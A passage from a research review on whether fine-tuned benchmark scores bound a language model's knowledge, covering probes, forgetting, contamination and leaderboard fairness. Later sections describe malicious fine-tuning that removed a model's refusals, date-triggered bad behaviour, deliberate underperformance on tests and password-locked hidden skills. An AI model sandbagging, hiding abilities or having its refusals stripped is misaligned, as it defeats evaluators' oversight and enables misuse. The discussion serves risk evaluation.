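With one biography per person, a linear probe predicted the employer barely better than chance until the word just before it. This suggests that the network had linked the employer to earlier sentences in the biography rather than to the person's name, so a question containing only the name did little to help it recall the employer. With five varied biographies per person, the probe could predict every fact from the beginning of the biography. Varied biographies of some people also made it easier to extract facts about others who had only one.

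Whether the first network "knew" where people worked depends on which prompts the researcher may use. If the prompt can include the opening sentences of a biography, which don't mention the employer, then the network knew nearly all the employers, and its fine-tuned score was far below its knowledge. If the prompt can include only the person's name, it knew very few. The first standard fits the definition of pretrained knowledge better, because the answer comes from pretraining and not from the prompt. But someone who wants to know whether a model can use a fact may reasonably prefer the second.

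Real pretraining text repeats famous facts in many forms, so this failure should mostly affect obscure ones. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* supports this with a similar test on commercial models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, meaning they could supply each one after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Without reasoning first, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3% of the obscure ones.

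Recall is a demanding standard here, because a model must correctly answer four questions about a fact, including two that reverse it. Still, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that these models couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. These models were not fine-tuned on the test, but many benchmarks involve training a model to give a short answer immediately, and a model trained this way may miss facts it could have reached by reasoning.

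### Answers a model recognises but does not produce

A model may also recognise an answer that it almost never gives. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues found that a linear probe ranked answers better than any score based on the model's output. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. It never produced the correct answer "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. Of the eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the model's probabilities ranked the correct one higher in only three. The probe ranked it higher in all eight and put "Volvo Buses" first among the candidates.

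Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the sampled answers. On average across the three models, the ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time, and the probe's choices 23.7%. When they added the correct answer to the list wherever it was missing, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%. The added answers came from a database and may have looked different from the models' own guesses. But they had trained the probe only on answers the models produced, so it could not have learned that database answers tend to be right.

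This suggests that a fine-tuned model that has to write out its answers may miss some that it would pick from a list. It doesn't prove that a fine-tuned model would have missed the same answers, since Gekhman and colleagues trained only the probe on questions of this sort.

### How the training facts change the score

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that the choice of facts used as training examples matters more than it should if fine-tuning only brought out what a model knows. They used questions about countries, sports and occupations to make two training sets, one with better-known subjects than the other. For example, one included a question about the occupation of the actor Vanessa Angel, and the other included a question about the occupation of the much more obscure Edwin Wallock.

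In both training sets, the answer to every question about a country was "USA", to every question about a sport "soccer", and to every question about an occupation "actor". The test contained only questions with other answers, so repeating a training answer could never help. Accuracy was 20.1% before fine-tuning, 44.5% after training on well-known subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones. All the training answers were true, and both sets were equally good examples of the question format.

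Ghosal and colleagues attribute the difference to a shortcut. A model can answer a question about someone's occupation by recalling the person, or by giving a word that often follows such questions, such as "actor". If it has learned little about the people in the fine-tuning set, the shortcut works better than recall, so fine-tuning strengthens it. The model then attends less to the name, even when it could recall the person. In their experiments, Llama 7B attended less to the name after fine-tuning on obscure people.

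They also prove a version of this for a transformer with a single layer. A fact's salience *S* measures how strongly the network links the subject to the right answer. The network can get a fact wrong when

attention to the subject ≤ *d*/*S*,

where *d* is a constant. A fact with half the salience needs twice as much attention to survive, so the shortcut damages weakly stored facts first. In a simulation, training on less popular facts gave worse results even though the network could complete all the facts in their original form before fine-tuning.

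Adding fine-tuning examples can lower a model's score. On history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Llama 7B scored 58.8% after fine-tuning on the whole training set and 61.4% after fine-tuning on only the half most familiar to it.

But Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 experiments on PaLM 2-S that the most familiar facts aren't always the best ones for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the model on equally large sets of facts from each of their four categories. They measured accuracy at a stopping point chosen using a separate set of questions, and again after 50 passes through the data.

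| Training facts | Accuracy when stopped early | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on reliably known facts after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with every prompt | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Right with some prompts | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

Every row started from the same pretrained model, but scores ranged from 25.8% to 43.6%. Training on facts the model got right with some prompts worked best, mainly because the model then answered more test questions about such facts correctly. After long training on unknown facts, it missed nearly half of the facts it had answered reliably before.

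Dividing the lowest score by the share of reliable answers the model kept after fine-tuning gives a corrected ceiling of 46%, still slightly below the 49.3% of questions it could answer with at least one prompt before fine-tuning.

The damage came mostly from actually learning the new facts, which took much longer than learning to answer with the old ones. Gekhman and colleagues could predict accuracy fairly well with a straight line:

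accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × *k* − 8.3 × *u*,

where *k* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and *u* is the same for unknown facts. If half of the training facts are new, learning all of them should cost about four points. In one such training set, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% between early stopping and 50 passes. Learning new facts also hurt accuracy on relations that weren't in the training set, so the problem isn't limited to confusion between similar questions.

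Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevents some errors but doesn't help establish an upper bound on what the model knows. With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Its accuracy on the whole test fell from 43% to 36% because it also declined to answer questions it would otherwise have got right.

Other models show the same effects. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on either 2,500 known facts, which gave 33.0% accuracy, or 2,500 unknown ones, which gave 27.6%. In a separate comparison, training on false answers reduced accuracy from 28.8% to 10.8%. The false answers can't have changed what the model learned in pretraining, so the low score mostly reflects what the fine-tuning taught the model to do.

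### Lost or only out of reach

When a fine-tuned model misses a fact that it could state before, the fact may be gone from its parameters, or it may still be there but the model can't retrieve it. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) adds that the model may have given the right answer in words that the scoring method doesn't recognise. All three problems lower the fine-tuned score, but if the model only fails to retrieve the fact, better training might recover it.

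*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) trained a model on one task and then on another. Performance on the first task dropped within the first 150 steps of training on the second. To check whether the knowledge was still there, the researchers briefly retrained the model on half of the first task's data and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when retraining began at any point in those 150 steps, and to 96% when it began at the end of training on the second task, so the model still had most of the knowledge it seemed to have forgotten.

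Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that such forgetting can reverse on its own. While a model trained only on new facts, its recall of old ones collapsed, then recovered, and later declined permanently. They attribute the collapse to a shift that affects all the old facts together. Removing a single direction from each parameter update restored recall of old facts in a pretrained language model. The later decline affected individual facts.

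This might help explain an earlier finding described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) that, after learning new facts, models become more likely to give the new answers even in unrelated contexts. It also means that a fine-tuned score can depend heavily on when training stops. A researcher who tested the model during the collapse would greatly underestimate its knowledge.

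### Too little training and too much

Early stopping limits the damage, but stopping too early means the model doesn't learn the task well. Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) measured both effects in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*. They fine-tuned BERT on up to 364,000 pairs of questions to judge whether the two questions in each pair mean the same thing. They then trained a linear probe on its last layer to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had swapped places, a task where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

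| Training pairs | Accuracy on the question task | Accuracy of the word-order probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.2% |
| 1,000 | 76.9% | 80.2% |
| 2,500 | 79.9% | 81.4% |
| 7,000 | 82.4% | 77.5% |
| 364,000 | 90.6% | 54.1% |

With 1,000 pairs, the model kept almost all the information about word order that a probe could read, but it did much worse on the question task than it eventually could. With the full set, it did well on the task, but the probe was close to chance. The number of parameter updates caused most of the loss. When Mehrafarin and colleagues gave each model the same number of updates, the probe did about as well after 7,000 pairs as after the full set. Fine-tuning the model again on a similar task with only 3,600 pairs did not restore the information.

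A lower probe score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model lost the information. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues point out in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) that the information may still be there in a form that a linear classifier can't read. They also found that a higher score need not mean new knowledge. After BERT was fine-tuned to judge grammar, a word-order probe that read only the first position in the sentence gained 4.7 points on average in the upper layers, while a probe that averaged all the positions gained only 1.5. Much of the information was already present, and fine-tuning seems to have moved it to the first position.

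In both studies, the probe tested something different from the task the model was fine-tuned on. A model can lose track of word order and still recognise paraphrases. Fine-tuning on the test itself should do less harm, since the training labels reinforce the knowledge required for the test. The risk is greater when the training and test items require different knowledge. In COPEN, for instance, a feature that doesn't help with football clubs might matter for fungi, and nothing in the training set would stop the model from losing it.

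*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) found that models from the Llama 3 family answered factual questions best after training on 240 examples, and that they often did worse with more. With 1,920 examples, the result depended on how well the model already knew the training facts. Fine-tuning on every available example may therefore produce a lower score than fine-tuning on a fraction of them.

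### When the ceiling can be trusted

On a test of unrelated facts, fine-tuning supplies few new answers, so even a modest loss of knowledge during fine-tuning can put the score below what the model knew before. On a test like COPEN, the model can make up for such losses by learning rules and cues. The score is then more likely to be an upper bound on what the model knew, but also more likely to be well above it.

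To limit how much fine-tuning understates what a model knows, a researcher should train on correct answers in a form the model can easily produce, leave out facts the model hasn't already learned, and stop when accuracy peaks on separate questions that resemble the test.

It is also safer to fine-tune the model several times, with different seeds, amounts of data and training lengths, and to use the highest score as the ceiling. That score is a valid upper bound if at least one run brought out everything the model knew. A single run can badly understate what the model knows, as it did for the small T5 that scored lower on COPEN after fine-tuning than it had zero-shot.

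Prompts, probes and reasoning can help find answers that fine-tuning missed. If a model reliably answers a question when given a good prompt, but the fine-tuned version gets it wrong, the researcher should count that question as known and raise the upper bound. Another check is to train a copy of the model to hide a similar skill unless the prompt contains a password, then see whether the planned fine-tuning recovers the skill without the password. If it doesn't, the method is too weak to support an upper bound. Success is weaker evidence, because a deliberately hidden skill may be easier to recover than the knowledge in question.

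These checks may still miss facts that a model can produce only in the context where it learned them. Supplying the opening sentences of the invented biographies was enough to elicit such facts, but researchers rarely know which passage a model learned a fact from. A fine-tuned score is therefore a more reliable upper bound on what a model can use to answer questions than on everything its parameters contain.

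## What fine-tuned scores can show in evaluations

A fine-tuned score can be a poor guide to what a model knew before fine-tuning and still be the right number to report, depending on the purpose of the evaluation. If the purpose is to measure prior knowledge, anything the model learns from the test's training items is contamination. If the purpose is to compare models, the same learning can make the comparison fairer, provided that every model gets the same training. If the purpose is to assess how someone could misuse a model after further training, an ability that the training adds should count as much as one the model already had and the training brought out.

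### What does this model know?

*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes three levels of contamination: training data may contain exact copies of test items, items with the same meaning, or other items from the same distribution, such as the other half of a randomly split benchmark. By this definition, fine-tuning a model on a test's own training items usually contaminates the test deliberately. The term is apt when the test is meant to measure what the model already knew, as BERT's inflated scores on COPEN's random split showed.

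A researcher who reports a fine-tuned score should also report the zero-shot score, the number of training items, what the training and test items have in common, and at least one control. These help readers judge how much of the fine-tuned score came from the training items. A learning curve is often the most useful addition.

| Training items | Pretrained model | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
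| None | 41% | 0% |
| 100 | 62% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 78% | 31% |

Fine-tuning on 100 items raises the pretrained model's score by 21 points but leaves the untrained network near zero, so most of the gain probably comes from learning what sort of answer the test requires. Going from 1,000 items to 10,000 adds 12 points for the pretrained model and 22 for the untrained one. At that stage the untrained network is clearly learning answers from the items, and the pretrained model probably is too. If fine-tuning brought out everything the model knew, 78% is a safe upper bound on its knowledge, but the true figure is probably closer to 65%. This estimate would be less reliable on a test like COPEN, where 100 items might teach a pretrained model a general rule that an untrained network can't learn.

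Training and test items can overlap in less obvious ways than a repeated question. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes three ways for test information to reach a model: items from the same source can end up on both sides of the split, training items can be near-duplicates of test items, and researchers can query the same test set so often that they begin to base their choices on its scores. The last applies to anyone who fine-tunes a model many times and keeps the best test score. Keeping the best score is still the safer choice for an upper bound, but the researcher should report the number of runs and the spread of their scores.

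*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) includes a thorough check for overlap between training and test data. The researchers compared the full instructions, not summaries, of all 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. They looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning.

The check for meaning matters because string matching catches very few reworded test items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of training and test items that pose the same problem in different words, then ran the filters that several AI developers have described, along with some standard alternatives. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the pairs from CodeForces, a set of competitive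 programming problems, and 0.6% of those from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

### When a zero-shot score is no longer zero-shot

A truly zero-shot score is hard to get from a model trained on much of the internet, where many benchmarks are available with their answers. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) use the title term to mean that a model's earlier training data include examples of a test's task, even if they don't include the test items themselves.

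Li and Flanigan studied 12 models, from the original GPT-3 of 2020 to models from early 2023, on 16 classification datasets. The dataset was older than the model's training data in 136 combinations of model and dataset, and newer in 56. The models were significantly more likely to beat the majority baseline, which is the score from always giving the most common label, on the older datasets. The difference does not seem to come from newer datasets being harder, because Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult for language models, and the accuracy of smaller models fine-tuned on each dataset showed no trend with its release date.

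More direct evidence comes from Alpaca and Vicuna, two models that other groups made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on small public datasets. Li and Flanigan searched these datasets for examples of each task. The fine-tuned model beat LLaMA by 7 to 15 points in all five cases where they found more than one example, but it beat LLaMA in only four of the 18 cases where they found none. One of those four had the largest improvement overall, 24 points, so examples don't fully explain the gains.

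The study's most striking result is probably its least informative about later models. Among 51 combinations of a model and a dataset newer than its training, with no sign of contamination, only one model significantly beat the majority baseline. But older models have more datasets that postdate their training, so these combinations over-represent the weakest models in the study. The result gives reason to distrust some impressive zero-shot scores from that period, but it doesn't show that far more capable models also depend on having trained on the task.

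More recently, Spiesberger and colleagues studied Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They searched 1% of its pretraining text and all of its later training data for items that would teach a model to solve a particular test problem. They found at least one for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the CodeForces problems. They also found exact copies of at least half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The developers have since corrected this error.

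They then measured how training on such items affected accuracy on questions the model had not trained on. They split MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of one half, with worked solutions from a stronger model. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When they mixed the reworded items into other training data at a rate of 4 in 10,000, their estimate of how common such items are in practice, accuracy on the held-out half still rose by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and two Qwen models. The search had found nothing resembling MuSR in Olmo's data, so this experiment shows only how contamination could affect a score.

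Spiesberger and colleagues call the gains shallow generalization, because they extended to new items from the same test but mostly not to related tests. The evidence on related tests is weaker. The related test for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28%, compared with 24% for guessing, and a model that can barely do a test may get better at reasoning without scoring higher. But the equal gains on both halves of MuSR can't come from memorised answers. They show that training on some of a test's items can raise the score on held-out items, and nobody would notice if the items that raised it were somewhere in a model's general training data.

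Developers may deliberately choose pretraining data that resembles benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and keeps those that make up the top 10% of the text.

Task contamination changes the meaning of both bounds on a model's knowledge. The zero-shot score, corrected for guessing, can still be a lower bound on what the model could answer before fine-tuning, but some of those answers may depend on rules and cues from earlier examples of the same test. A small gap between the zero-shot and fine-tuned scores becomes ambiguous, as does a low excess description length. Fine-tuning may have taught the model little only because pretraining had already taught it the same things. The only remedy is to know what was in the earlier training data, which is one reason to want the reporting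 that *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) calls for.

### Which model is better?

If one developer includes thousands of multiple-choice questions in pretraining and another doesn't, the difference between their models' zero-shot scores partly reflects how well each model was prepared for the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) don't regard such preparation as cheating, and they doubt that anyone could detect or prevent it. They propose giving every model the same large amount of preparation before the test.

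They tried this on 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The tests were the multiple-choice questions of MMLU and the mathematics problems of GSM8K. Bigger models trained on more text naturally do better, so they fitted the equation

accuracy = *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*,

where *C* is the computation used in pretraining, *c* is the point at which models begin to beat chance, and *r* is the accuracy of random guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same amount of computation. They chose that date because developers had begun to describe practices such as adding instructions and questions to pretraining data.

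The table gives this gap in percentage points before and after all the models had the same fine-tuning. It also includes two checks, described below.

| Comparison | Test | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without extra task training | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models, other tests rewritten as multiple choice | ARC Challenge | 12.0 | 1.4 |
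| | HellaSwag | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the gaps that remained after fine-tuning was statistically significant. The older models gained much more from fine-tuning than the newer ones, as we would expect if the newer ones had already received similar training.

For the first check, the researchers compared two groups of older models and gave one group extra task training. This produced gaps like those between older and newer models, and further fine-tuning of both groups removed them. For the second, they used ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which normally score a model by the probability it gives to each written-out answer. Newer models had no significant advantage on these tests until the researchers listed the options and asked the models to choose one. Conversely, scoring MMLU by the probability of written-out answers almost eliminated the newer models' advantage. Newer models therefore seem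 to have done better on MMLU mainly because they were better at multiple-choice questions, rather than because they knew more for the same amount of computation.

Pretraining still mattered after fine-tuning, even though the mathematics training set had about 600,000 examples, enough to teach a great deal. The amount of computation used in pretraining still predicted scores very well after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is even less likely to have erased the differences between models on MMLU, because the 100,000 fine-tuning examples came from other multiple-choice tests and could not have supplied most of the facts that MMLU covers.

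The findings are also compatible with newer models being an improvement. They compare models trained with equal amounts of computation, and a newer model may be much smaller for the same amount. For instance, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters roughly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion, which costs far more to run.

Giving models the same fine-tuning also affects claims that abilities emerge suddenly. Without task examples, the older models began to beat chance on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pretraining. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they did so at 5.6 × 10²⁰, less than a twentieth as much. Practice with the format revealed knowledge in small models that had appeared to have none.

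### Ranking models by their potential

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training set, for a total of 1,464 fine-tuned models. For each one, they tried three learning rates and used separate questions to choose the best version.

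They measured how similarly different benchmarks ranked the models, with and without fine-tuning, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree about every pair of models and 0 if they disagree about as many pairs as they agree on. The average was 0.52 without fine-tuning and 0.76 with it. Leaving ties aside, two benchmarks agreed about which of two models was better 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% of the time after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For NQ-Open, a test of short factual questions, the average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

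Consistent rankings could be an artefact if fine-tuning made every test measure the same thing, such as how fast a model learns. Zhang and colleagues addressed part of this concern by measuring how well each model predicted text from 2025, which none of the models could have trained on. For pretrained models without instruction training, the ranking on this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it (0.78 on average). Fine-tuning therefore seems to reveal a ranking that pretraining had already established.

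It's less clear what the ranking measures. Zhang and colleagues say they measure a model's potential, meaning what it can achieve after adaptation. This is the right quantity for a company choosing a model to fine-tune. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the larger ones may have learned more from the same examples, so the ranking may not match what the models knew before fine-tuning.

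The choice of benchmarks may also make the method look more reliable than it is. Zhang and colleagues left out six candidate benchmarks because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as a failure to improve more than a fifth of the models. The same problems may well arise on a new benchmark. The method is also costly, many benchmarks no longer come with training data, and outsiders can't easily fine-tune commercial models.

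Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) argue in *Leaderboard Incentives* that equal tuning would change how developers behave. Suppose model A is slightly better than model B, and each developer can raise its model's score by putting effort into training for the benchmark. If neither does, B's developer can overtake A with a little effort. A's developer can prevent this by training enough to put A out of reach. But then B's developer has no reason to train, so A's developer would rather save the effort, which gives B's developer a reason to train again, and no pair of choices is stable. Chen and colleagues prove that current leaderboards generally have no Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no developer would gain by changing only its own effort.

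If a benchmark's organisers first tune every model on the same data, further training improves each model's score little, so a developer needs much more of it to overtake a rival. Under certain conditions, the only equilibrium is one in which no developer trains for the benchmark and the ranking follows the models' underlying quality. In a case study with five Qwen2.5 models, the organisers tuned for 3,000 steps, after which a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more to change the order.

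The proof treats a model's quality as a single number for each benchmark and assumes that developers know one another's numbers. Real developers know less, and they compete on many benchmarks at once. But the argument requires only that further small gains take sharply more resources, and learning curves often flatten in this way.

### When the ranking depends on the training set

Equal training is fair only if the training set suits all the models equally. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* argues that suitable sets are often unavailable and that scores depend on which set is used. The researchers fine-tuned a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, differed by more than 16 percentage points between the best and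 worst collections.

This matters most for absolute scores. If all the models train on the worst collection, they may all score badly but still rank in the right order. But a collection can also favour some models over others, for example if its solutions are in a style that one model family already uses. Experiments with password-locked models showed that training on correct answers may recover little of a model's ability if those answers are hard for it to imitate.

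The proposed alternative uses reinforcement learning and needs only one labelled example. First, the model trains on that example and receives a reward for each correct answer, which teaches it the form of the task. It then answers each benchmark question 32 times and receives a reward for each attempt that matches its most common answer to that question, whether or not that answer is correct. The training does not use the real answers to the benchmark questions.

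MATH500 scores differed by less than one point when the researchers changed the labelled example. This isn't quite comparable to the 16-point difference between fine-tuning sets, because all three examples came from MATH500 while the fine-tuning sets came from four different sources. A closer comparison would use several fine-tuning sets sampled from the same source.

The procedure greatly reduced some apparent differences between models. Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra reasoning training had scored 27 points higher on average than the original model. After every model had gone through the procedure, the gap nearly vanished, though versions that had learned from a stronger model's solutions kept some advantage. A Llama model's score on MATH500 rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, while the score of a version trained for reasoning fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. Unless the Llama model learned its mathematics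 from one example and its own guesses, most of the original gap between the two can't have been a difference in mathematical ability.

Rewarding the most common answer is also an appealing way to study a model's prior knowledge, since it can't add facts that were in neither the model nor the questions. The model may still learn to repeat its own most common mistakes, and it will not learn right answers that it gives only rarely. On a test of medical diagnosis, a model trained without the labelled example answered "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses. The method also uses the test questions for training, which could lead to overfitting, but when the researchers trained models on half of MATH500, the models scored nearly the same on both halves.

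For one small model on GSM8K, the procedure took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, while fine-tuning on a large training set took 32 times as long. The procedure doesn't suit tasks such as writing code, where correct answers may look so different that voting is of little use.

### What could someone make the model do?

Anyone can fine-tune a model once its parameters are public, so a developer deciding whether to publish them needs to know what the model could do after someone with bad intentions trains it further. It doesn't matter whether that training reveals a dangerous ability or creates one. A fine-tuned score may therefore be the right measure of risk even if it badly overstates what the model knew before fine-tuning.

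OpenAI used fine-tuning in this way before it released gpt-oss, an open model with about 120 billion parameters, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then tried to do what this attacker would do, using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods.

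One part of the training rewarded the model for complying with requests it had learned to refuse. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and general abilities stayed intact. This part is close to pure elicitation. The released model scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer, so that score did not measure what it knew.

The rest of the training aimed to make the model as capable as possible in biology and computer security. For biology, the researchers trained it on relevant questions with access to a web browser. For security, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a prepared system. These included challenges from high-school and university competitions. The researchers used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training and kept the professional challenges for the final test.

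Even after the extra training, the model did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold in both areas. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and was behind on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models on those tests, but on most of them another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss without the extra training. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

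Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open models they compared it with. They acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could do with the other models. The bias makes gpt-oss look like a larger addition to existing risks than it was, so it doesn't undermine their conclusion that the addition was small. It would be a serious flaw in a study that concluded the addition was large.

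If a fine-tuned score bounds what a model knew before fine-tuning, it is an upper bound. In misuse evaluations, the score is a lower bound on the worst case, because any level OpenAI's researchers reach is possible and a more skilful attacker might get further. It estimates the worst case itself only if the researchers tried at least as hard as any real attacker would, which is why they specified the attacker's resources and used their best methods.

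The floor also depends on the test measuring a real ability. A model can learn to spot the right option from its wording and score high without becoming more dangerous, so checks for such cues and for overlap between training and test items matter here too. An evaluator can safely ignore whether the ability came from pretraining or fine-tuning.

### How close should the training items be to the test?

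Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a dilemma in using fine-tuning to find out what a model can already do. If the training items are close to the test, the model may learn the ability from them. Redwood gives the example of a model that behaves badly only when a certain date appears in its prompt. Even GPT-2 could probably learn this from examples, so success after training would not show that a model had the ability beforehand. Training items further from the test are less likely to teach the ability, but they may also fail to bring it out. For instance, a model could do its best on the training items and still deliberately underperform on the test.

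The dilemma matters less when evaluating the risk of misuse. If an attacker could collect items close to the test, the evaluator should fine-tune on such items too, and anything the model learns from them is part of the threat. The dilemma still fully applies when evaluating what a model might do without further training, because an ability the evaluator has just taught the model is not evidence of what it can do in use.

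Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MMLU's set of questions from other tests was enough to remove the newer models' advantage on the multiple-choice versions of ARC and HellaSwag. They conclude that the training items should resemble the task but need not closely resemble the test set. Training on such items works when the obstacle is an unfamiliar format, but it may not be enough when a model has to learn a procedure, such as comparing 21 candidates by kind, or when it is hiding what it can do.

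A researcher can also fine-tune copies of the model on several training sets, ranging from very close to the test to quite distant from it, and report all the scores. If even the distant items produce a high score, the model probably had most of the ability already, unless those items taught a rule general enough to cover the test. If the score falls as the items become more distant, either the close items taught the model something new or the distant ones failed to elicit what it could already do. Fine-tuning a password-locked copy on the distant items can help show which explanation is right.
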